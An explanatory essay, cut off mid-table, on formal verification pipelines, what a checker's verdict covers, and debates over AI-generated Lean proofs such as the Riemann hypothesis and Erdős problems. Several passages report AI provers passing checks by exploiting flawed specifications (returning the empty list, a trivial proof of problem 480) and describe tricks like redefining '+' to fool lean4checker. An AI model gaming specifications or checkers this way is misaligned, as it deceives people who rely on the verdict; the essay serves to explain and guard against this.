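# Relying on verified pipelines without understanding them, and how that trust fails

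## What a verified pipeline is and what its verdict covers

Formal verification means proving, in a language exact enough for a computer to check, that a program or a mathematical claim meets a precise written statement. A verified pipeline is the chain of tools that produces such a proof, checks it, and turns the proved program into something that runs. The chain ends in a verdict, accepted or rejected, and is attractive because people can act on the verdict without following the reasoning. Even the person writing a formal proof can finish it before fully understanding it, as Barendregt and Wiedijk remark in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. They compare the feeling to stepping up for a stair that isn't there.

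AI systems now write many of these proofs. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the designer of the Lean proof system, describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed the library's tests, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. That is a strong result, but the theorem alone would also hold for two functions that copy their input and compress nothing.

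### A sorting function, from statement to running program

Take a function that sorts lists of whole numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Its specification is the precise statement of what it has to satisfy. Sullivan, in *Week 9*, of a set of course notes on Lean, writes it in two clauses. For every input list:

- the output is in order, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it;
- the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

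Suppose the author forgets the second clause. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list now passes, and the checking is still correct, because an empty list has no items out of place. This specification is vacuous, meaning that a program can meet it for a trivial reason, so meeting it shows nothing. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, shows the same mistake for arrays, where a loop that overwrites the contents with the numbers 1 to n satisfies "in order". If the author forgets the first clause instead, a function that returns its input unchanged passes.

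The second clause counts copies because requiring only "the same items" could allow a sort to keep just one copy of a repeated item. The quicksort tutorial in F*'s *Case Study* deliberately begins with a specification that has this weakness.

The empty list has passed verification in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with machine-checked proofs, reports a task whose specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. The specification put the condition "appears exactly once in the output" in the wrong place, so it said that an item is in the output if and only if it is in the input and appears exactly once in the output. For an item missing from the output, both sides of that equivalence are false, so the equivalence holds. A model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification,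 and the checker accepted the proof. Nobody had checked that the specification required the input's items to appear in the output.

Once both clauses are in place, someone has to write the function, and a prover, which can be a person, a program or an AI system, has to produce the proof. Sullivan's function is insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in a list that is already in order. The proof uses two facts about a single insertion. It leaves an ordered list ordered, and it adds the new item without losing or duplicating any other. Induction on the length of the list then proves both clauses for the whole sort. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) also splits its proof, for a quite different sorting algorithm, into a permutation part and an ordering part.

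The finished proof then goes to the proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the checker is part of a much larger system that also includes editors, libraries and tactics (small programs that look for proof steps). The verdict depends on the kernel, the small core that every accepted proof must pass through. After that, a compiler translates the function into machine instructions, which sort data only when a processor runs them.

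The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold and that nothing else checks. For the sorting function, it includes the definitions of "in order" and "same items", the kernel, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. It doesn't include the proof, the tactics or the AI system that may have written both the proof and the program. It also doesn't include the function's source code, because the kernel has checked the proof about that code, so a user who trusts the base doesn't need to read the code.

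### Why designers keep the kernel small

Barendregt and Wiedijk contrast finding a proof with checking one in terms of decidability. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but a program can always determine whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. A formal proof is essentially a sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can check that step by comparing a few strings of symbols. To find the proof, somebody had to think of the two facts about insertion, which no rule of logic supplies. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to an automated professor and one that checks them to an automated student. The professor has the harder job but can choose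 his topics, while the student must work through whatever he is given.

The prover can be enormous, badly written and full of errors, provided that a small program checks its output. Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who built the proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s, stressed this, and Barendregt and Wiedijk named the de Bruijn criterion after him. A system satisfies the criterion if a small program can independently check its proofs. In practice, the system stores each proof in full, down to the individual logical steps. A sceptic can then write their own checker and run the stored proof through it, trusting only that checker and the logic.

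Robin Milner reached a similar end by another route, because he had run out of memory. His first proof checker, built at Stanford in 1972 and called LCF (for Logic for Computable Functions), stored whole proofs, and they filled the machine. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner decided that its successor at Edinburgh would keep only the theorems and discard the steps, the way a lecturer with a small blackboard rubs out the early parts of a proof. Without stored proofs, the system needed another way to stop a buggy tactic from declaring a theorem it hadn't proved, so Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. The only starting values of that type are axioms, and the only operations that yield new ones are the rules of inference. The language's type checker rejects any other way of making one. Because only the kernel can create theorems, a faulty tactic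 may fail or prove something useless, but it can't produce a false theorem unless the kernel itself is at fault.

Both designs have drawbacks. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that a sceptic has to trust an LCF-style system's kernel, because the system produces no certificate, a record that a separate program could use to confirm the answer. Stored proofs provide one, but they are bulky. Both designs also depend on people being able to read the critical code, which was not always realistic. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, recalls a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, an early automatic prover. For years, Moore said, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe them would have done better to read the proofs themselves.

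A kernel can be far smaller than that. The first version of Lean's had about 6,700 lines of code, according to *The Lean Theorem Prover*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), describes an attempt to make the trusted code as small as possible. Their system accepts a machine-language program from an untrusted source if it comes with a proof that the program never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory outside a permitted range. A user has to trust under 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for Java systems at the time. Of those lines, 1,865 are the specification, which mostly describes how the processor behaves, so with a checker this small, most of what a user has to trust is the statement of what it checks.

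### The four links

For "accepted" to mean that a particular computer sorts correctly, four things must be true: the specification is adequate, the checker is sound, the proof is about the object that runs, and the assumptions about the environment hold. If any of these fails, the data may come out wrong even though the verdict is "accepted".

A specification is adequate if it expresses what people meant, and no proof can establish that. Pollack separates two questions that a reader should ask about any machine-checked result. A machine can answer the first, "Is it a theorem?", because it is a formal question. Only a person can answer the second, "What theorem is it?", because it compares a formula with an informal intention. Answering it takes less work than reading the proof. The reader needs only the statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends,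 directly or through other definitions, which for sorting comes to perhaps a dozen lines. The reader must also trust the software that displays those lines, since the kernel works on an internal representation and not on the text on the screen.

One can prove things about a specification, for instance that a function that always returns the empty list violates it. Such proofs are worth doing, but someone still has to think of the empty list and decide whether the two clauses are enough for the job. A payroll office that sorts records by surname may need people with the same surname to stay in their earlier order, and neither clause requires that.

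A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows by the rules of a consistent logic. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of one in Lean's kernel in July 2026. A proof can partly establish that a checker is sound. *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts from a checker so primitive that people can judge it by reading, then builds up through successively more capable checkers to an eleventh level, a simplified version of a full automatic prover, using proofs to justify the stronger checkers. The bottom level still rests on human judgement. De Bruijn thought it was misplaced to demand that a checker justify itself. He argued that if we doubt a man's story, it should not help that the same man assures us just as convincingly that it is true, and we should look for support from somebody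 else.

Proof can largely establish that the program that runs matches the one that was proved correct, but this takes considerable effort. The proof about insertion sort concerns a function on mathematical lists, while the processor runs instructions that a compiler produced. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output is equivalent to the source program. According to Sergey, this took 146,000 lines of specification and proof, and CompCert still relied on an assumed description of the hardware's behaviour and an unverified parser. Other projects require trust in different tools. Slides from the Lean project describe a verified privacy library, used at Amazon, whose deployed code goes through a purpose-built translator that users trust in place of the Lean compiler.

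Verification also depends on assumptions about the environment in which the code runs. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, lists typical ones: there is enough memory, no other process changes the variables halfway through, the hardware is not faulty, and an outside service keeps its format. Any of these can become false long after the proof is finished. A proof can include an assumption as an explicit condition ("if there is enough memory, then ..."), but it cannot ensure that a particular machine meets that condition when the code runs.

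The links overlap, so the same failure can fit under several of them, and how it is classified matters less than whether anyone checked for it. For example, people informally proved that binary search (which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search) is correct for integers of unlimited size, but forgot that in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things classifies this as a case of proving the wrong properties, but acknowledges that it could just as well be called a broken assumption. It could equally be classified as a gap between the proved object and the running one.

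### Honest mistakes and selection for acceptance

How likely each link is to fail depends on where the proofs come from. Traditionally, the prover is a person or tool that makes accidental mistakes, which have no particular connection to the checker's weaknesses. A wrong step in the insertion proof will almost certainly break a rule of logic, and the kernel will reject it. The kernel would miss the error only if it happened to fall on an obscure case that the kernel handles badly.

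Training a prover by rewarding accepted output, or running it a thousand times and keeping whatever passes, favours anything that gets accepted, however it was produced. If a gap in the specification or a bug in the kernel offers an easier route than a genuine proof, training or repetition will tend to find it, even if nobody intends to deceive. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because reinforcement learning "is just so good at finding these backdoors."

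Opinion has shifted on how seriously to take deliberate attempts to deceive users of proof assistants. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who conceals shortcuts in a verified operating system, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on screen, and wrote that building proof assistants to withstand such things "smacks of paranoia". Lean's current manual, the Lean Language Reference, separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones in *Validating a Lean Proof*, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For everyday honest work, it recommends little more than a glance at the check marks in the editor. A further command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes unfinished proofs elsewhere in the project. In the strictest procedure, a person writes the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation,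 replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves that statement. The manual reserves this procedure for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards, which leaves it unclear how much checking an ordinary AI-written proof should get. Even with the strictest procedure, according to the manual, the user is trusting the logic, the kernel, the tool, the isolation, and the person who wrote the statement.

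The specification also needs to be more complete when the program comes from a prover selected purely for acceptance than when it comes from a competent programmer. If the specification says only "the output is in order", the programmer will very probably still write a working sort, because they know what sorting is for and fill the gap without noticing it. Selection for acceptance doesn't favor a prover that fills the gap, because a program that always returns the empty list also meets the specification and is shorter.

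## Deciding whether a check can stand in for understanding

A programmer who knows what sorting is for has knowledge that a checker lacks. Since the 1970s, when a computer did a large part of a famous proof, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about how much of that knowledge the people who rely on a result also need.

### Proofs too long for their referees

The Four Colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and took one with the fewest regions. They drew up a long list of small arrangements of regions and argued, largely by hand, that any such smallest map must contain one of them. A computer checked that each arrangement could be replaced with something smaller, and that a four-colouring of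 the smaller map could be turned into one for the original. So the supposed map can't exist.

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg report that a computer checked 1,482 arrangements to prove the four colour theorem, and they recount the dispute that followed. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof". He regarded the computer run as an experiment that a bug or a hardware fault could have spoiled, so people knew the theorem in the way they know a result in physics. He held that a real proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and verify it as a whole. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered a year later that ordinary proofs have an empirical part too, since readers assume that somebody did the calculations correctly.

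Surveyability also excludes too much. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no individual can survey it. According to Tanswell and Berg, even mathematicians who worked on it think it contains many errors, but they accept it because they expect experts could fix each one.

The part of the Four Colour proof that people could check by hand was little better verified than the computer's part. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof in the 1990s, but gave up and devised a simpler one, again with a computer. They knew of nobody who had verified the hand-checkable part in full. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in Coq that covered both parts, including the correctness of the programs that went through the cases. A sceptic now has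 to judge whether Gonthier's definitions of a map and a colouring are right, and trust Coq's kernel.

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%, which is the density of a greengrocer's stacked oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it, then reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it and were too exhausted to continue. It is hard to know what the 99% measured. The journal published the proof anyway, and Hales started Flyspeck, a project to redo all of it in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, which he and about twenty collaborators finished in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians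 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, still puts consistency and reliability first among the things that matter to him in mathematics.

Much of the case for relying on a verdict rests on how often the alternative, human refereeing, fails. Nobody has a good figure for how often referees pass a wrong proof. In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), Leslie Lamport repeated an estimate, based on what he called anecdotal evidence, that up to a third of published papers contain one. Individual cases are easier to document. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky accepted only in 2013 that the theorem was false. By then he had turned to proof assistants, largely because of experiences like this.

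There is also more mathematics than anyone can check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck" because researchers can't verify everything they build on, and so rely on people they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a stranger's work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers at once, some with Lean code. A sign error had forced the retraction of three of them, none of which had Lean code, by the time Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) appeared on a blog run by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard.

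### What readers add to a proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic argument against program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof only after it has survived their colleagues' scrutiny. Colleagues read it, lecture on it, simplify it and find other proofs. They also use the theorem in their own work, where a false one tends to cause trouble. Nobody will do this for proofs about programs, because they are long and dull. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

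They were right that nobody would read such proofs, but nobody has to. The social process of reading and arguing can move to the kernel, which checks the proofs, and to the statements being proved, including definitions that many projects share.

This reply doesn't answer two parts of the argument. Mathematicians who use a theorem test its statement as well as its proof, but a specification written for a single program doesn't get that testing. De Millo and his colleagues also warned that people who believe a structure is provably right tend to remove the safety margins they added when they were less sure, so when it does fail, it fails badly. A better kernel doesn't help with this second problem and may make it worse.

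In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that "program" can mean either an abstract procedure, about which people can prove theorems as they do in geometry, or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Claims about physical machines are empirical. A theorem about the procedure therefore supports a claim about the machine only with the added premise that the machine behaves as the model describes, and that premise can be supported only by observation.

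Many verification researchers replied, some furiously, that they had never claimed otherwise. A better reply is that engineers can write down a model of a processor once, test it against real hardware, and reuse it for every program they verify. Proof then removes one large source of error and leaves a smaller, visible one. Fetzer was right about what a verdict covers, but his argument doesn't favour understanding over checking, because someone who follows every line of the insertion-sort proof knows no more about the memory chips than someone who relies on the checker.

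In pure mathematics, the same worry applies only to the computer that runs the checker, and a doubter has easy remedies, such as running the check again on different hardware. Tanswell and Berg quote Buzzard as saying "you can choose your level of paranoia".

Better checkers cannot answer the objection raised by William Thurston, a Fields medallist. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are a means to it. He thought that few people in the Four Colour dispute seriously doubted the theorem, and that what people wanted was to know why it was true.

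Thurston had also seen what can happen when results come faster than explanations. Early in his career he proved a string of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although plenty remained to be done. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into spreading his way of thinking. He proved fewer theorems himself as a result, but the subject grew.

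A verdict can be correct and still leave out most of what mathematicians wanted, though none of this is a reason to doubt the verdict itself. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes a milder version of this point when he tells the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but cannot judge whether that is interesting.

### When formalising taught the author something

Formal proof has sometimes supplied the understanding that Thurston cared about. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, publicly asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had found. Their new foundation for parts of analysis depended on it. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the argument but was not completely sure of it, and he suspected that hardly anyone else had gone through the details. He called the challenge the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and volunteers led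 by Johan Commelin took it on in Lean. Six months later, The Aperiodical noted that Lean had verified the hard part. The group completed the rest in July 2022.

Scholze wrote afterwards that when he set the challenge, he had not understood why his own argument worked. The volunteers had to formalise a fair amount of convex geometry to prove a well-known lemma. Watching them do this, he realised that the key step in the proof was reducing a non-convex problem over the real numbers to a convex one over the integers. Commelin also found a way to avoid one of the heavier pieces of machinery.

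Scholze learned this by spending months answering questions from people who were rebuilding his argument piece by piece. Nobody gets that chance when a Lean file arrives finished. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a September 2026 post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions that Anthropic had just formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem and that it "hardly caused a stir".

### The dispute in 2026

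In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow concludes that Lean now works as a time-stamp, letting mathematicians claim a theorem before they write it up in a form that others can follow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with its results fully formulated in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related questions, had just made public three results that Lean had verified, but held back another because its verification had not finished. Once mathematicians have secured credit this way, they have less reason to write up their proofs for others.

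Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports a version of Thurston's complaint from David Bessis, a mathematician turned writer. Bessis argues that verifying AI proofs in Lean may reduce or eliminate the insight mathematicians normally get from a new proof, because people can't always parse a proof that Lean accepts. He thinks the enthusiasm comes from mistaking mathematics for a process of churning out theorems from rules. François Charton, of the start-up AxiomMath, replies that software can also translate a Lean proof back into a sketch or a series of lemmas for a human reader.

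Some of Lean's most committed users share part of the worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but say that a rush to formalise everything, if done badly, would more likely than not do "lasting damage".

Starting with its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI tools make it much easier for people to write papers solving important open problems when they don't understand the problem or the area. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must appear and speak, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

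All the proofs must be in the paper, so the video plays no part in establishing that a theorem is true. The committee wants fewer weak submissions and speakers who can answer questions. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list shows 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. The committee calls the rules experiments. One weakness is that nobody can interrupt a recording, so a well-rehearsed author might get through without understanding much.

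### The Riemann hypothesis, checked before anyone could explain it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release, which had no accompanying paper, as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments.

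A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof, on four grounds.

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. It takes one line of code: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
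- The code compiles. Dozens of people had built it and obtained the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported file, which is inert, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

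*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked the export, about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean's own kernel is far slower. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers of the exported file, but Maier reports that its run had not finished on the morning of the 22nd. By then Lean's checker had accepted every file separately, and four other kernels had accepted the proof, so the discrepancy mattered little. It is still a reason to look at the logs before relying on such an announcement.

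Far fewer people could explain the proof than could check it. Maier wrote that nobody could explain it from end to end, including Alpöge, who said he had not mastered large parts of it. Alpöge first said that an unpublished prose version was over 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and that the real figure is 60,000.

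*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a serious trial of Charton's idea of translating back. It is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with three AI systems in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so it outlines the argument but leaves out the hardest parts.

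The formal proof shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, along with a longer edition meant for readers. All six kernels accepted the short edition when Rubinstein checked it, so much of the original length was unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about the proof. The social process that De Millo and his colleagues described has started, but only after the kernels had accepted the proof.

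De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would withhold the word "proof" until people can grasp the argument and share it. Their main reason is that a reader can, in principle, check an intelligible proof alone, without taking anyone's word for it. A checker provides some of that independence. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun con-leche instead of trusting Alpöge, Claude and the joint statement, though they then have to trust con-leche and the machine. But rerunning it won't show them why the hypothesis holds.

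### When a verdict is enough

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing how the proof goes, because the results use only the hypothesis's statement. For any verified result, a sound verdict is enough if the intended use depends only on the statement exactly as written. If the use depends on anything more, it helps to know which kind of understanding is missing.

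- *Noticing that the wrong question was answered.* About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's post that the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. Catching this takes an understanding of the statement and of what people want it for, and no knowledge of the proof. Somebody needs it every time. A user can leave it to others only when independent experts settled the statement beforehand, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis.
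- *Carrying the result to new cases.* Alpöge's proof also covers a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families to which mathematicians often extend the hypothesis. Whether the method would reach them is a question about the argument, and the verdict is no help with it. The same goes for software. The insertion-sort proof relies on being able to put any two items in order, which is true of whole numbers but fails for decimal data that include the special value "not a number". A person who followed the proof knows which step breaks. Anyone who plans to extend a result, or to use a program outside its stated conditions, needs this kind of understanding or has to get a new proof.
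- *Repairing the result when an assumption changes.* A theorem that rests only on the axioms of mathematics will probably never need repair, while a verified program may need it with every new library or processor. AI provers have made this less of a problem, since it may be cheaper to ask for a fresh proof than to understand the old one. The difficulty comes when the prover fails. A failed search doesn't show whether the new claim is false or merely hard to prove, and somebody who knows what the old assumption was for can often tell. An organisation that can't switch the system off while it waits for an answer should have such a person before the assumption changes.

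Sometimes a simple measurement is enough. The theorem about the verified zlib doesn't establish whether the library makes files smaller, but a user can check by compressing a few and comparing the sizes.

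## Checking that the theorem says what was meant

Without reading the proof, a reader can take five steps to compare the statement of a single formal theorem with what people wanted it to say.

1. *Read the statement and everything declared above it.* Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions once, near the top of a file, and adds them to later theorems. If the assumptions contradict each other, every theorem that includes them holds trivially. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, gives this as a simple way for a worthless proof to look believable.
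2. *Unfold the definitions.* The reader follows them down until only familiar ones remain. Symbols such as the plus sign count as definitions too.
3. *List the axioms.* An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three: equivalent propositions are equal, a rule about quotients, and the axiom of choice. Anything else is an extra assumption, a placeholder for a missing proof, or a decision to trust the compiler instead of the kernel.
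4. *Compare the theorem with a statement fixed in advance.* As in the strictest procedure in Lean's manual, someone other than the prover writes that statement and a program does the comparing, because two statements can look the same on screen and differ underneath.
5. *Prove small test facts about the definitions.* A new definition of "prime" should hold for 7 and fail for 1 and 9.

### A plus sign that multiplies

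*A better Lean checker* (Rute, May 2025) contains a two-line Lean file with the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines the plus sign, within that file, to mean multiplication of natural numbers. Since 1 × 0 is 0, the kernel correctly accepts the theorem. The file compiles and passes lean4checker, an official tool that replays compiled files through the kernel. Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still print "1 + 0 = 0".

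Reading only the theorem doesn't reveal that the plus sign has been redefined, and neither does checking the list of axioms. Reading the whole file does, but in a long development the redefinition could be thousands of lines away. Unfolding the definitions also works if the reader looks up the plus sign, but hardly anyone would think to do that.

Comparing the theorem with the fixed statement catches the redefined plus sign even if nobody suspects it. In a file that somebody else wrote, "+" means ordinary addition, so the two stored statements differ and the comparison fails. Test facts are less dependable. In Rute's file, where "+" means multiplication, 2 + 3 = 5 fails because 2 × 3 is 6, but 2 + 2 = 4 passes. In a separate, clean file, both tests pass, but they don't check Rute's theorem.

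Rute wanted the Lean developers to support a tool that makes this comparison. Two unofficial ones existed, including SafeVerify, by a user called GasStationManager. In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro, who was building an independent Lean checker, pointed out that confirming a compiled file is well formed proves little, since the file could be empty. He also found that SafeVerify trusted any other files a submission imported, so a submitter who controlled one of those files could put unchecked material in it.

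The Lean developers have since built a tool called Comparator. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), it requires the theorem and every declaration its statement depends on to be identical in the trusted file and the submission. That covers Rute's example, but it doesn't detect errors in the trusted statement.

### When 1/0 has a value

Some wrong statements come from conventions that rarely cause trouble. A Lean function must return something for every input of the right type, so Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Kevin Buzzard explained in a 2020 blog post, *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*, that this leads to no contradiction. Lean's division is a different function from the mathematician's, but the two agree whenever the denominator isn't zero. The rule that (a/b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero, so nobody can use it to prove that 1 = 0.

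Lean's convention that division by zero gives 0 changes a theorem's meaning when the statement allows a zero denominator. For example, "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is true in Lean because x = 0 satisfies it, although the statement is false in ordinary mathematics. Similarly, a specification for a numerical routine might require the relative error, |computed − true| / |true|, to be below 1%. When the true value is 0, the quotient is 0, so any answer passes.

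Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar trap, because it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a bank's specification uses natural numbers and requires the balance minus the withdrawal to be at least 0, every withdrawal satisfies it. Mathlib also assigns the sum 0 to an infinite series that doesn't converge, so a theorem that some sum is less than 1 may be about a series that has no sum.

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 × 2 equals 0. Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Conjectures* that if a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the kind of number, a solver can answer either 0 or 1 and prove it, because Lean determines the kind of number only after the answer is given. Their remedy is to declare the kind of number first.

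They also describe a definition that was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean treats a polynomial as having a coefficient for every power of x, with zeros above the highest power that occurs. Zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. Trying to prove that 1 + x qualifies would have revealed the mistake at once.

For the second step, these cases suggest checking each division, subtraction, root, infinite sum or limit in the statement to see whether the hypotheses exclude the inputs for which the ordinary expression has no value. If they don't, the reader works out what the statement claims for those inputs. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis passes this check because it excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Mathlib assigns it one.

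### Erdős problems solved in an easier reading

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, often in several places with slightly different wording. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, catalogues them on a website. Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains, states many of them in Lean, and AI provers have worked through large numbers of them.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on the collection's statement of problem 124, and it found a proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right. A few hours later Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked that question, in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. But a 1996 paper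 by Erdős and three co-authors contains a harder version, which the proof did not appear to address. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 too, and miswritten it.

The Lean statement of 124 also had an unintended extra hypothesis. Firsching and colleagues report that this didn't matter because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Removing the hypothesis would still have left the easier problem, and somebody had to read the 1996 paper to notice that.

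Problem 480 is a plainer failure. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

A larger run shows how much the number of problems reported as resolved can depend on interpretation. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection, and Firsching and colleagues credit it with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine statements covering seven problems, and consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

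The remaining problem, 741, depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, that share may approach a limit or keep swinging between a higher and a lower value. The system disproved the claim for sets whose share approaches a limit, and proved it when "density" means the higher value. The question is still open for the lower value. Whether 741 is solved therefore depends on which definition the reader chooses, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle which one is right.

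Sometimes nobody can state a problem faithfully because its original wording is defective. Problem 978 asked whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values free of high powers. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed several more conditions, including that the polynomial's degree is not a power of two, and the informal version now includes them. Firsching and colleagues cite problem 728 as one whose source contains a mathematical error. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as solved autonomously by an AI, with no earlier solution found. Because of the error in the source, anyone repeating that claim should specify which wording of the problem was solved.

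### How often the statement is wrong

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalised statements, which are formal statements that don't mean the same thing as the informal claim. The table uses categories and counts from Firsching and colleagues.

| What went wrong | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formal text departed from the source | 140 (48%) | Problem 944 asks whether a graph exists, but the statement fixed the set of vertices beforehand |
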